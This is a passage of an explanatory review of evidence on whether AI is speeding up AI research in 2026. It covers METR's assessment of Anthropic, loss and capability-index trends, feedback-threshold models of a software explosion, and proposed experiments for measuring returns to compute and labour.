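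Even then, the causes would be hard to separate completely. Some methods save more compute in larger runs, so a jump in compute can make existing methods more valuable and lower the loss by more than the old trend predicts. The extra drop would look like the result of better research on a plot of loss against compute.

The next few models should help to test gw's account. If the recent models mostly made up for lost time, the fall in loss should slow from 0.156 a year towards the average for the period from GPT-4's release to November 2026, which METR's fitted lines imply was about 0.05 a year. Any slowdown may take a while to appear, because OpenAI's unreleased internal model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2.

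### Anthropic's loss curve

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He was responding to Pachocki's proposal that AI companies use loss to set common limits, which no company would cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Anthropic's published loss curve for Claude runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so a lower curve doesn't mean a better model, and only the shapes can be compared. METR has since added to its November analysis that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks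 this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

That comparison partly supports gw, because a company without a long stall shows a smaller break. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss would fall faster in the same year. Better AI tools or a larger supply of chips could have affected both companies, but Anthropic's change is so unclear that it is only a hint of a common cause.

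### Why capability scores did not break in 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows no large speedup in the overall capabilities of OpenAI's models, although one might expect one if pretraining suddenly improved seven times as fast. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's best score rose by about 15 points a year from September 2024 to December 2025, and by about 18 points a year from then until GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April 2026. Over those four months, the faster rate added little more than one point, which is less than the uncertainty of two or three points in each score.

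Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggested an explanation in a note of 5 December. According to Techkoll, they found no break in METR's own capability index either. They think models differ both in how well the base model predicts text and in how well they use extra output, such as a long chain of reasoning before the answer. Both indices let models write as much as they need, so a company can raise its scores by improving the use of output while the loss barely changes. OpenAI seems to have shifted between these two sources of progress over time.

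In a hypothetical case, better use of output might have added 12 points to the score in 2025, and better pretraining 3. If better use of output added 5 points in 2026 and better pretraining 10, the loss would fall much faster than in 2025, but the score would rise by the same 15 points.

The first source can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but ECI scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gap is about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace of the best models. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training by trial and error. Pretraining loss reflects none of the gain from reinforcement learning because, as Kaplan notes, a base model has not been through that stage.

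Ivanov estimated how much reasoning models improve without any change in their base models' loss. He predicted the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their base models' loss and their release dates. With base-model loss held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress did not depend on lower loss. The proportion may differ at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose base models Ivanov could not test.

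METR describes its notes as less carefully reviewed than its reports, and this note presents its explanation as a hypothesis. But the explanation fits Ivanov's results and the comparison between GPT-4o and o3. If it is right, a sharp break in one measure can be a sign that a company has changed where it looks for improvements. Telling whether overall progress has sped up requires a measure that includes both sources.

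### The acceleration of 2024

Capability scores did break from their trend earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures: the ECI, an index of mathematics benchmarks, the machine-learning test WeirdML, and METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time.

For each of the four measures, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the earlier results, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola, and checked which best predicted scores over the following six months. It then repeated the test, adding more of the data each time. A single straight line since 2023 did clearly worse than the alternatives on three of the measures. The best description overall was one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, whose scores started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On the ECI,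 Epoch AI estimates that scores rose 6 points a year for ordinary models and 14 for reasoning models.

Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the results can't show whether progress jumped to a new steady pace or has been speeding up gradually. Reasoning models also arrived alongside heavier use of reinforcement learning and inference compute, and Epoch AI could not separate their effects.

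WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line fit it best. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions companies have not been training for. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did show an acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning therefore works well. Progress on tasks without quick checks may not have accelerated.

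This is the best-supported acceleration, because three measures agree and the result held when Epoch AI prepared the data in four different ways. It happened because people found a better way to train models; AI agents were not yet useful enough in 2024 to have caused it. Scale also contributed, since this kind of training would probably have failed on a model as weak as GPT-2. The episode is therefore good evidence that scale makes new ideas usable, but almost no evidence that AI systems themselves speed up research.

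### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR looked for that second effect inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

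METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous and would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

The public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. METR dated each model by when most of Anthropic's staff could use it. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

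Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Outside data show a similar pattern for Anthropic alone. In Epoch AI's scores, Anthropic's best public model improved by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, from then until Fable 5 came out in June 2026. But much of the speedup comes from Fable 5, which scored almost five points more than Anthropic's previous best model, released less than two weeks earlier.

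dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits a one-time jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. The possibility of a jump matters because Fable and Mythos belong to a larger class of model than the Opus series. METR found that newer unreleased models continued the faster trend, which is evidence against a jump alone. But we can't tell from the graph how much of the change was a jump and how much was a lasting increase in pace.

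### How much of it came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI help accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

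If 80 per cent means four fifths of the extra speed, then without AI help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. AI raised that to 2 times, multiplying the pace by about 1.7. The same calculation gives a factor of about 1.2 for METR's low figure of 1.3 and about 2.1 for its high figure of 3. These factors agree well with the estimates of research output inside the companies, although the two are not fully independent, since METR saw much of the same internal evidence.

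Readers can't check the attribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, which readers would need to tell whether gains came from better research or larger training runs. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much.

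nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong page, proposes a rival cause. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and the pace then stayed roughly constant, as OpenAI's had. The whole frontier did not double its speed twice. Each company doubled its own speed once, so Anthropic may only have been late to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, the same change that had sped up OpenAI.

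This objection is serious because it explains the size and shape of the acceleration without assuming any help from AI agents. But it also has to explain why the acceleration began only in late 2025, when Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that February. The later change would have to come from doing this training on a much larger scale. METR saw internal data that could help settle the question and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but only for October 2026. For late 2025, its view is close to nostalgebraist's.

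Whether progress keeps accelerating would help tell the two explanations apart. Late adoption would increase the speed of progress once, while help from AI should keep growing as the models improve. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### Google DeepMind's report

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

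A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, sounded more impressed. He said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

Both statements could be true. If each improvement takes more work than the last, AI help might only be keeping the pace from falling. The interview also came after the report, so AI's contribution may have grown in between. But an executive's remark about recent gains is much weaker evidence than a capability index the company has tracked over time. Judging by that index, Google DeepMind remains a counterexample to the view that heavy use of AI automatically speeds up progress.

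### What is known about speed and cause

Progress on mathematics and programming became roughly twice as fast when reasoning models arrived in 2024. A second, industry-wide acceleration is possible but not established. Anthropic's models have improved faster since late 2025, OpenAI's scores have stayed close to their earlier trend despite the steep fall in pretraining loss, and Google DeepMind reports a steady rise. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers probably reflects the industry better than its figure of 1.9 for Anthropic.

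Much less is known about the cause. Only METR's assessment attributes most of an acceleration to AI, and it rests on a subjective judgement about one company. The two other clear breaks, in reasoning models and in OpenAI's pretraining loss, both began before AI agents did a large share of the research. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to expect the larger effect later. Lorica reports that he thinks a burst of better training algorithms, found partly by AI, could come as early as 2027.

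## Whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself

AI can speed up research, as it seems to have done at Anthropic, without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration. The acceleration sustains itself only if each gain in capability adds more than enough research effort to produce the next one. Cunningham and colleagues expressed this requirement in terms of measurable quantities and made a first attempt to check whether it holds.

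### The condition

Suppose algorithmic efficiency, A, rises by 1 per cent. Let v be the percentage by which this raises capability, and let u be the percentage by which a 1 per cent rise in capability raises research effort. Effort then rises by u · v per cent. In the idea production function, this raises the growth rate of efficiency by λ · u · v per cent, while harder ideas lower it by β per cent. Growth therefore speeds up if λ · u · v is greater than β. Dividing both sides by β gives:

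r · u · v > 1

Here r is the return to research, λ/β. If AI does all the research and each 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 1 per cent to research effort, then u · v is 1 and the condition for a software explosion simplifies to r above 1. The longer condition also applies while people still do most of the research. But Cunningham and colleagues have to treat researchers, AI systems and experimental compute as parts of a single quantity of effort, and assume that a return measured mostly on human research also holds for AI.

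### The calibration

One estimate of r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have companies' staff and the supply of chips, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or about 1.

They define capability so that its natural logarithm is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across models, the score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), or about 7 points each time it triples. If better methods raise capability as much as adding the compute they save would, v is 6.5.

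The condition then requires u above 1/6.5, or 0.154, so each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

Research effort has had to triple each year to keep efficiency tripling. Better methods add about seven ECI points a year. The feedback loop can replace hiring and chip purchases only if that gain alone triples research effort.

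To estimate the strength of the feedback, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, AI had no clear effect on engineers' speed. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent per point, which makes r · u · v about 0.56. On these numbers, the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself.

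In a METR research note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of AI capability on research the most uncertain link, and they don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### How fast algorithmic efficiency grows

The conclusion depends heavily on assuming that efficiency triples each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates close to that rate. They imply halving times of six to eight months, but they measure different things. One concerns the compute needed for training, and another is based on the falling price of running open models.

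Other estimates are much higher. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates the rate at about tenfold a year when later stages of training are included, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. An earlier study that Ho co-wrote, based on capability scores, gives sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests an even higher rate.

The estimates differ so much partly because companies rarely disclose training compute, and partly because few benchmarks cover a long period, since AI models soon reach the top scores on most of them. Statistical models also tend to assume that every company has equally good methods at a given date. Parker Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, has argued that this assumption could make the growth rate in Ho's study up to nine times too high.

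MIRI's figure tracks the least compute that any model has needed to match an existing level of capability. A developer can lower that minimum by training a small model on a larger model's output, but the feedback loop depends on improvements at the frontier, which the figure doesn't measure.

The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' formula to different growth rates. Only the second row's calculation is in their paper. The 1.5-fold rate is their figure for progress at small scale, which is roughly what might remain if training runs stopped growing.

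| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research, r | Extra effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 3-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 60-fold | 3-fold | 3.7 | 4% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.68 | 23% |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 1.4 | 11% |

With Ho's tenfold rate, the threshold falls to 7 per cent, and a fourfold uplift over 16 points passes it. The uplift would just meet the threshold at a rate of about sevenfold. But if research effort grows fivefold a year, the threshold rises again. Effort may well be growing faster than it used to, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

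The tenfold rate is hard to reconcile with the other numbers, though. If v is 6.5, a tenfold gain in efficiency adds 15 ECI points. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose 14 points, from 144.6 in March 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026. Better methods would then explain the whole rise, and larger training runs would explain none of it.

This suggests a check that doesn't require knowing how fast efficiency grows. If research effort triples and better methods supply half of a 14-point yearly rise, the threshold is 16 per cent, falling to 8 per cent if they supply all of it. For a 9 per cent gain per point to be enough, methods would have to supply about nine tenths of the rise. Two studies that Tadepalli cites attribute only about half of recent progress to methods. Ho thinks training compute grew little in the year before February 2026, so methods' share may have risen. Still, the conclusion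 is harder to reverse than the table suggests.

Ho leans against an explosion, but gives about a 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold gain from software in one year. A higher growth rate raises the return to research, but if much of that growth came from using a few scale-dependent methods in ever larger runs, researchers contributed less to it.

Dividing growth rates also assumes that efficiency grows steadily. If its growth is speeding up, the ratio understates r, because some of the effect of recent effort has yet to appear. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had accelerated, so this error could matter.

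### How much research effort a better model adds

The fourfold uplift is no more reliable than the growth rate. It is self-reported by Anthropic's staff, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. The staff were also describing their work with Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap is between Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The figure covers engineers' own work, whereas research effort in the model also includes experimental compute. If labour has a weight of 0.55, as Ryan Greenblatt suggested, making labour four times as productive raises total effort only 2.1-fold. This is about 5 per cent per ECI point, which would be too little to sustain the feedback even if efficiency grew tenfold a year. Respondents to METR's survey thought that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. The best ECI score rose 14 points over that period,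 so the increase was only 3 per cent per point.

However, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, so the loop could already have crossed the original threshold. Suppose uplift reached only 1.3 over the first ten points and then rose to 4 over the last six. Each of the last six points would have added 19 per cent, which is above that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to grow with capability, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

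Another way to estimate u is from a company's spending. If the company divides its research budget efficiently, each input's weight in research effort equals its share of the budget. Then u is the share spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by the percentage increase in their number that would be worth as much as a one-point gain in ECI. Estimates of that increase from older data on the trade-off between training and inference compute range from 15 to 30 per cent.

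If the higher value is right, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15 per cent threshold. With the lower value, even the whole budget would fall just short. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share companies actually spend. The older estimates may also undervalue capability, because a better model can do some tasks that no number of copies of a weaker model could do.

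### The money loop

So far, the calculation holds chips and data fixed. If revenue from better models pays for more of them, the condition gains one term for training compute and data and another for the compute used in research:

r · u · v + m · (v_T + v_D) + r · v · m · s > 1

Here m is the percentage rise in revenue from a 1 per cent rise in capability, v_T and v_D measure how strongly capability responds to training compute and to data, and s is compute's weight in research effort. The formula assumes that purchases of compute and data grow in proportion to revenue.

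Cunningham and colleagues leave estimating this version for later, but a rough calculation shows how much the extra loops could matter. If the first term is 0.56, v and v_T are both 6.5, s is two thirds, and data is left out, the total passes 1 when each ECI point raises revenue by 4 per cent. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year while the best ECI score has risen about 14 points a year, so revenue has grown about 8 per cent per point. If better models caused all of that growth, the total would be about 1.4.

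That total is probably too high. Revenue also grows because more people learn to use existing models, and much of the money companies spend comes from investors rather than customers. A total of 1.4 should also make capability scores accelerate, but there is no clear sign of this across the industry since reasoning models arrived. Still, the calculation shows that feedback including hardware could cause acceleration even if the software loop alone is well below the threshold.

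Such an acceleration would take longer, because suppliers have to make the chips and build the data centres. Spending has grown fast. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and a company can keep tripling its spending only while that spending is small compared with the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not yet affected productivity or employment at their firm.

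Economy-wide models are similarly sensitive to bottlenecks. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold for explosive growth at just 13 per cent of tasks automated, assuming that tasks only people can do never hold back the rest. If they do, growth trails off unless automation spreads quickly enough.

### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

The core loop requires AI to get better only at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms and could accelerate on their own, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy.

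Suppose each 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency speeds up its own growth by 0.2 per cent. If the effect of efficiency on broad capabilities weakens by 0.3 per cent at the same time, growth in those capabilities slows by about 0.1 per cent, even though research on algorithms is accelerating.

This could happen if AI gets much better at tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, but lacks the data to improve at messier work. The acceleration of 2024 roughly fit this pattern, appearing mainly in tests of mathematics and programming. But a narrow system might discover a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, and the gains could then spread quickly.

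An acceleration can also fade because AI improves only part of the training process. Suppose a training run spends 50 units of compute on a process that AI can improve and 50 on one that it can't. Each time AI halves the compute needed for the first process, the total falls from 100 to 75, then to 62.5 and 56.3. Overall efficiency rises by 33 per cent, then 20 per cent, then 11 per cent, and it can never exceed twice its starting level. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

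A spurt can also end because a method is close to its limit. If a piece of code already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, research can't make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Speeding up one step may also barely shorten the whole process, as happened when AlphaEvolve improved one calculation in Gemini's training. A few months of rapid gains in one kind of optimisation would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

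### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by asking what happens to one small extra improvement. If it leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, its effect grows with each development cycle, much as an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person. The reproduction number is:

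R_AI = χ · a / σ

Here a is the gain in research productivity from a small rise in AI research capability, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. (This σ is not the elasticity of substitution.) If capability is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, σ equals β and χ · a equals λ · u · v. R_AI then equals r · u · v, so the two papers give the same threshold.

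Burtsev's model adds the delay before an improvement helps with research. If R_AI is 1.2 and the delay is six months, the effect of an extra improvement can grow by at most 20 per cent per cycle, or 44 per cent a year, however much a company spends. Progress may therefore look ordinary for a long time after R_AI rises just above the threshold of 1. Heavy spending can also produce fast progress while R_AI is below 1, so a steep capability curve doesn't establish which side of the threshold a company is on.

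Simulations show how much feedback can matter even when it is weaker. Burtsev sets a ceiling on capability and measures the time to reach 50 per cent of it, which represents human-level AI, and 80 per cent, which represents superintelligence. Burtsev sets the pace without feedback so that human-level AI takes 24 years, in line with recent expert surveys.

| Feedback | Years to 50% | Years to 80% |
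|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 96 |
| R_AI always below 1 | 21 | 74 |
| R_AI slightly above 1 for a while | 13 | 25 |
| R_AI far above 1 for a while | 4.5 | 5 |

Even when the feedback never sustains itself, it brings the second level forward by 22 years. In the last two cases, R_AI eventually falls below 1 because progress gets harder near the ceiling. A new kind of AI system could raise the ceiling and start another period of acceleration. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different outcomes, so the years are not forecasts.

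The model also implies that a test based only on Anthropic's internal feedback could miss an acceleration across the industry. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own research, and each gains 0.4 more from the other's improvements through publications, staff moves or shared tools. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1.

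### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

Cunningham and colleagues represent everything a better model contributes with one number, u. Tadepalli splits that contribution into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research work a unit of inference compute can do on tasks AI can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform at all. A software explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and extra progress on one can't make up for too little on the other.

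If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever more cheaply, but research waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same AI workforce has to spread itself over more tasks. Each requirement has its own return, which must be above 1:

r_E = g_E / g_R

r_C = k · s · g_H / ((1−σ) · g_R)

Here g_E, g_R and g_H are the yearly growth rates of efficiency, research staff and METR's time horizon. The share of horizon growth that comes from software is s, k converts longer horizons into automated work, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

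For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates into a logarithmic growth rate of 0.92 a year (2.5-fold) and divides it by 0.86 for staff growth, which gives an r_E of 1.07. This is very close to the threshold, so whether r_E falls above or below it depends on which estimates are used. Used alone, the estimate based on the price of running models gives 1.36, while the one that counts only scale-independent improvements gives 0.1.

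The feedback looks stronger when measured by capability. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI do 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Counting only the 46 per cent of horizon growth attributed to software gives an r_C of 3.45.

But the 60 per cent comes from 15 tasks longer than four hours, none of which took people more than 18.5 hours. Including tasks between one and four hours long lowers k from 1.31 to 0.52 and r_C to about 1.4. If σ is also zero, so that tasks can't replace one another at all, r_C falls to about 0.5. The tasks tested also have automatic scoring and clear goals, so AI may be slower to take over real research.

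To allow for such uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from ranges based on published evidence. Both requirements held in 49 per cent of them. As Tadepalli stresses, this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the chosen ranges and on the model being right. A more informative result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the draws. Knowing efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent.

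Tadepalli's value of 1.07 and Cunningham and colleagues' 0.56 are compatible because they describe different stages. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better model adds to research now, when people and experiments still account for most of the effort. Tadepalli asks where growth would eventually lead as AI takes over more tasks. So the loop could be too weak to sustain itself today and still become strong enough later.

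Tadepalli's result also leaves out experimental compute. Eth and Davidson halved their return to allow for a fixed supply of chips, and doing the same here would lower r_E from 1.07 to about 0.54. But the estimate could also be too low, because the model treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as a gain in efficiency on that task, and the time-horizon data don't show how large that gain might be.

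## How feedbacks that run together could be measured

Estimates of the feedback differ partly because they draw on the same few years, when AI companies bought more chips, hired more researchers and improved their algorithms at once. To measure what each contributes, someone has to find or create a case in which only one of them changes.

### Why past growth cannot settle the matter

Suppose the pace of progress is K^a · L^(1−a), where K is experimental compute, L is research labour and a is the weight on compute. The table shows how many times faster progress becomes when the inputs triple.

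| Weight on compute (a) | Both triple | Only labour triples | Only compute triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.4 |

If a company has always tripled both inputs together, its progress triples whatever a is, so no one can estimate the weight a from its records. But if AI triples the research workforce while the stock of chips stays fixed, progress becomes 2.4 times as fast when a is 0.2 and only 1.25 times as fast when a is 0.8.

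In reality, the inputs have grown at slightly different rates. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold. If staff grew 2.5-fold and experimental compute kept pace with capacity, research effort grew about 2.6-fold a year with *a* = 0.2 and 3.1-fold with *a* = 0.8. That difference is too small to be useful when estimates of the growth in algorithmic efficiency range from threefold to tenfold. Whitfill and Wu tried to use changes in relative prices instead, but got opposite answers from two reasonable versions of their model.

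Efficiency has also been rising, which makes λ hard to measure separately from β. The return to research, r, is 1.5 whether λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6 or λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, and steady growth in effort would eventually produce the same growth in efficiency in both cases. But if AI suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, progress would at first speed up almost eightfold with λ at 0.9 and only twofold with λ at 0.3.

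### Problems with the measurements

Because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly, analysts usually infer it as a residual, the improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain. Suppose a new model is as good as one trained with nine times its predecessor's compute using the old methods. If outsiders believe the company tripled its training compute, they conclude that efficiency tripled too. If compute actually rose sixfold, efficiency rose only 1.5-fold. Such errors have become more likely because many leading companies stopped disclosing pretraining compute in 2024, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*.

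Even direct comparisons between models give very different answers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a common scale, and its estimates of the yearly gain in capability at a given amount of training compute range from 0.1 to 1.6 units. The data also contain too few models of different sizes to show whether the gains depend on scale.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes a bias that more data of the same kind would not remove. Companies decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work in small tests. If the companies with the best algorithms also use the most data, a statistical model attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. The model overestimates progress if good algorithms lead companies to use less data.

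Whitfill simulated this with the dataset sizes and release dates from Ho and colleagues' study of language models. The true rate of progress in the simulation was 45 per cent a year. The estimate was 16.5 per cent when better algorithms tended to go with more data (a correlation of 0.5), and 93 per cent when they tended to go with less (a correlation of −0.5). The size of the error depends on how much companies' algorithms differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

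Asking researchers how much AI helps them avoids these calculations but adds other errors. Chan and colleagues note that people may overrate a new tool, or underrate one they have grown used to. Staff may also stop mentioning a task once AI has taken it over, because they no longer think of it as part of their job. And companies can leave out weak results or, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment, redact the most informative ones.

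### Giving teams different amounts of compute and labour

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that the debate needed experiments more than further analysis of existing data. They proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. With random budgets, the teams with the best ideas don't systematically get the most compute.

Cunningham and colleagues would randomise labour as well. One design would give four groups of teams their usual resources, three times the labour, three times the compute, or three times both. If output is proportional to research effort and the inputs have equal weights, an elasticity of substitution of 1 means that tripling either input alone raises output 1.73-fold. The two gains then multiply to the threefold gain from tripling both. If the elasticity is 0.5, tripling either input alone raises output only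 1.5-fold. These gains multiply to 2.25, and the shortfall from 3 shows that a shortage of one input limits the gain from adding the other.

Research output varies so much that a 1.5-fold gain is hard to tell from a 1.73-fold gain. Suppose a typical team's output differs from the average by a factor of about 1.65. Even if the weights were known, a reliable test would need about 190 teams with extra labour and 190 without. With ten times the labour, the predicted gains would be 1.8-fold and 3.2-fold, and about 13 teams in each group would be enough. A few large increases in labour would therefore be more informative than many modest ones, but not many companies could give even 13 teams ten times their usual staff.

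An experiment like this would measure the effect of labour and compute more directly than any other design. It would also be the most expensive, and more spending wouldn't fix its weaknesses. Teams in one company share code and ideas, so a discovery by a well-supplied team also helps the others, which makes the measured effect too small. Teams may need months to adapt to a new mix of people and chips. A software explosion would multiply labour far more than tenfold, so researchers would still have to extrapolate.

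### Using AI agents as the researchers

Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing human labour with cheaper AI labour in such experiments. At the average costs in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, 380 attempts at a one-chip research task would cost about $107,000 with AI models and $3.5 million with human experts. Experimenters can also give an AI agent the same task many times, whereas a person would remember the answer.

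The experimenter has to set how much compute each run uses, though. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that runs using more of their compute budget scored higher. The correlation was 0.55 across 312 runs, even when comparing only runs with the same agent and model. But an agent may carry on for longer because its search is going well, in which case success causes the higher compute use. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) lists what a causal test would have to match besides compute, including the models, the time limits, and the rules for human help and for when to stop.

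*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment with this kind of control. An agent tries to improve a smaller AI system within a fixed budget, and the experimenters decide whether it may change the training data, the harness (the software through which the model uses tools), or both of these and the training settings. When one agent could change only the harness, the system's score on a set of command-line tasks rose from 30 to 41 per cent. The model stayed the same, so the gain can't have come from better training.

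Doubling the budget from $500 to $1,000 improved the result in three of the four combinations of agent and benchmark that Meng and colleagues tried. Four combinations are too few to establish a rate of return, and the budget covered training, evaluation and data generation together, so their effects can't be separated. Meng and colleagues also haven't tested whether the improved systems do better research in the next round, the step that would close the feedback loop.

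Results for agents may not apply to people, since today's agents often run out of useful ideas sooner. This matters less for predicting a software explosion, because AI labour is what would multiply. The larger problem is that future agents may use compute quite differently from current ones.

Anthropic's limits on Fable 5's help with frontier AI development are another obstacle for outsiders. Willison (2026) warns that users may never know when the limits apply. If so, an experiment with Fable 5 could underestimate what the model can do, and the experimenters would have no way to correct for it.

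### Changing the model, asking managers and testing at several scales

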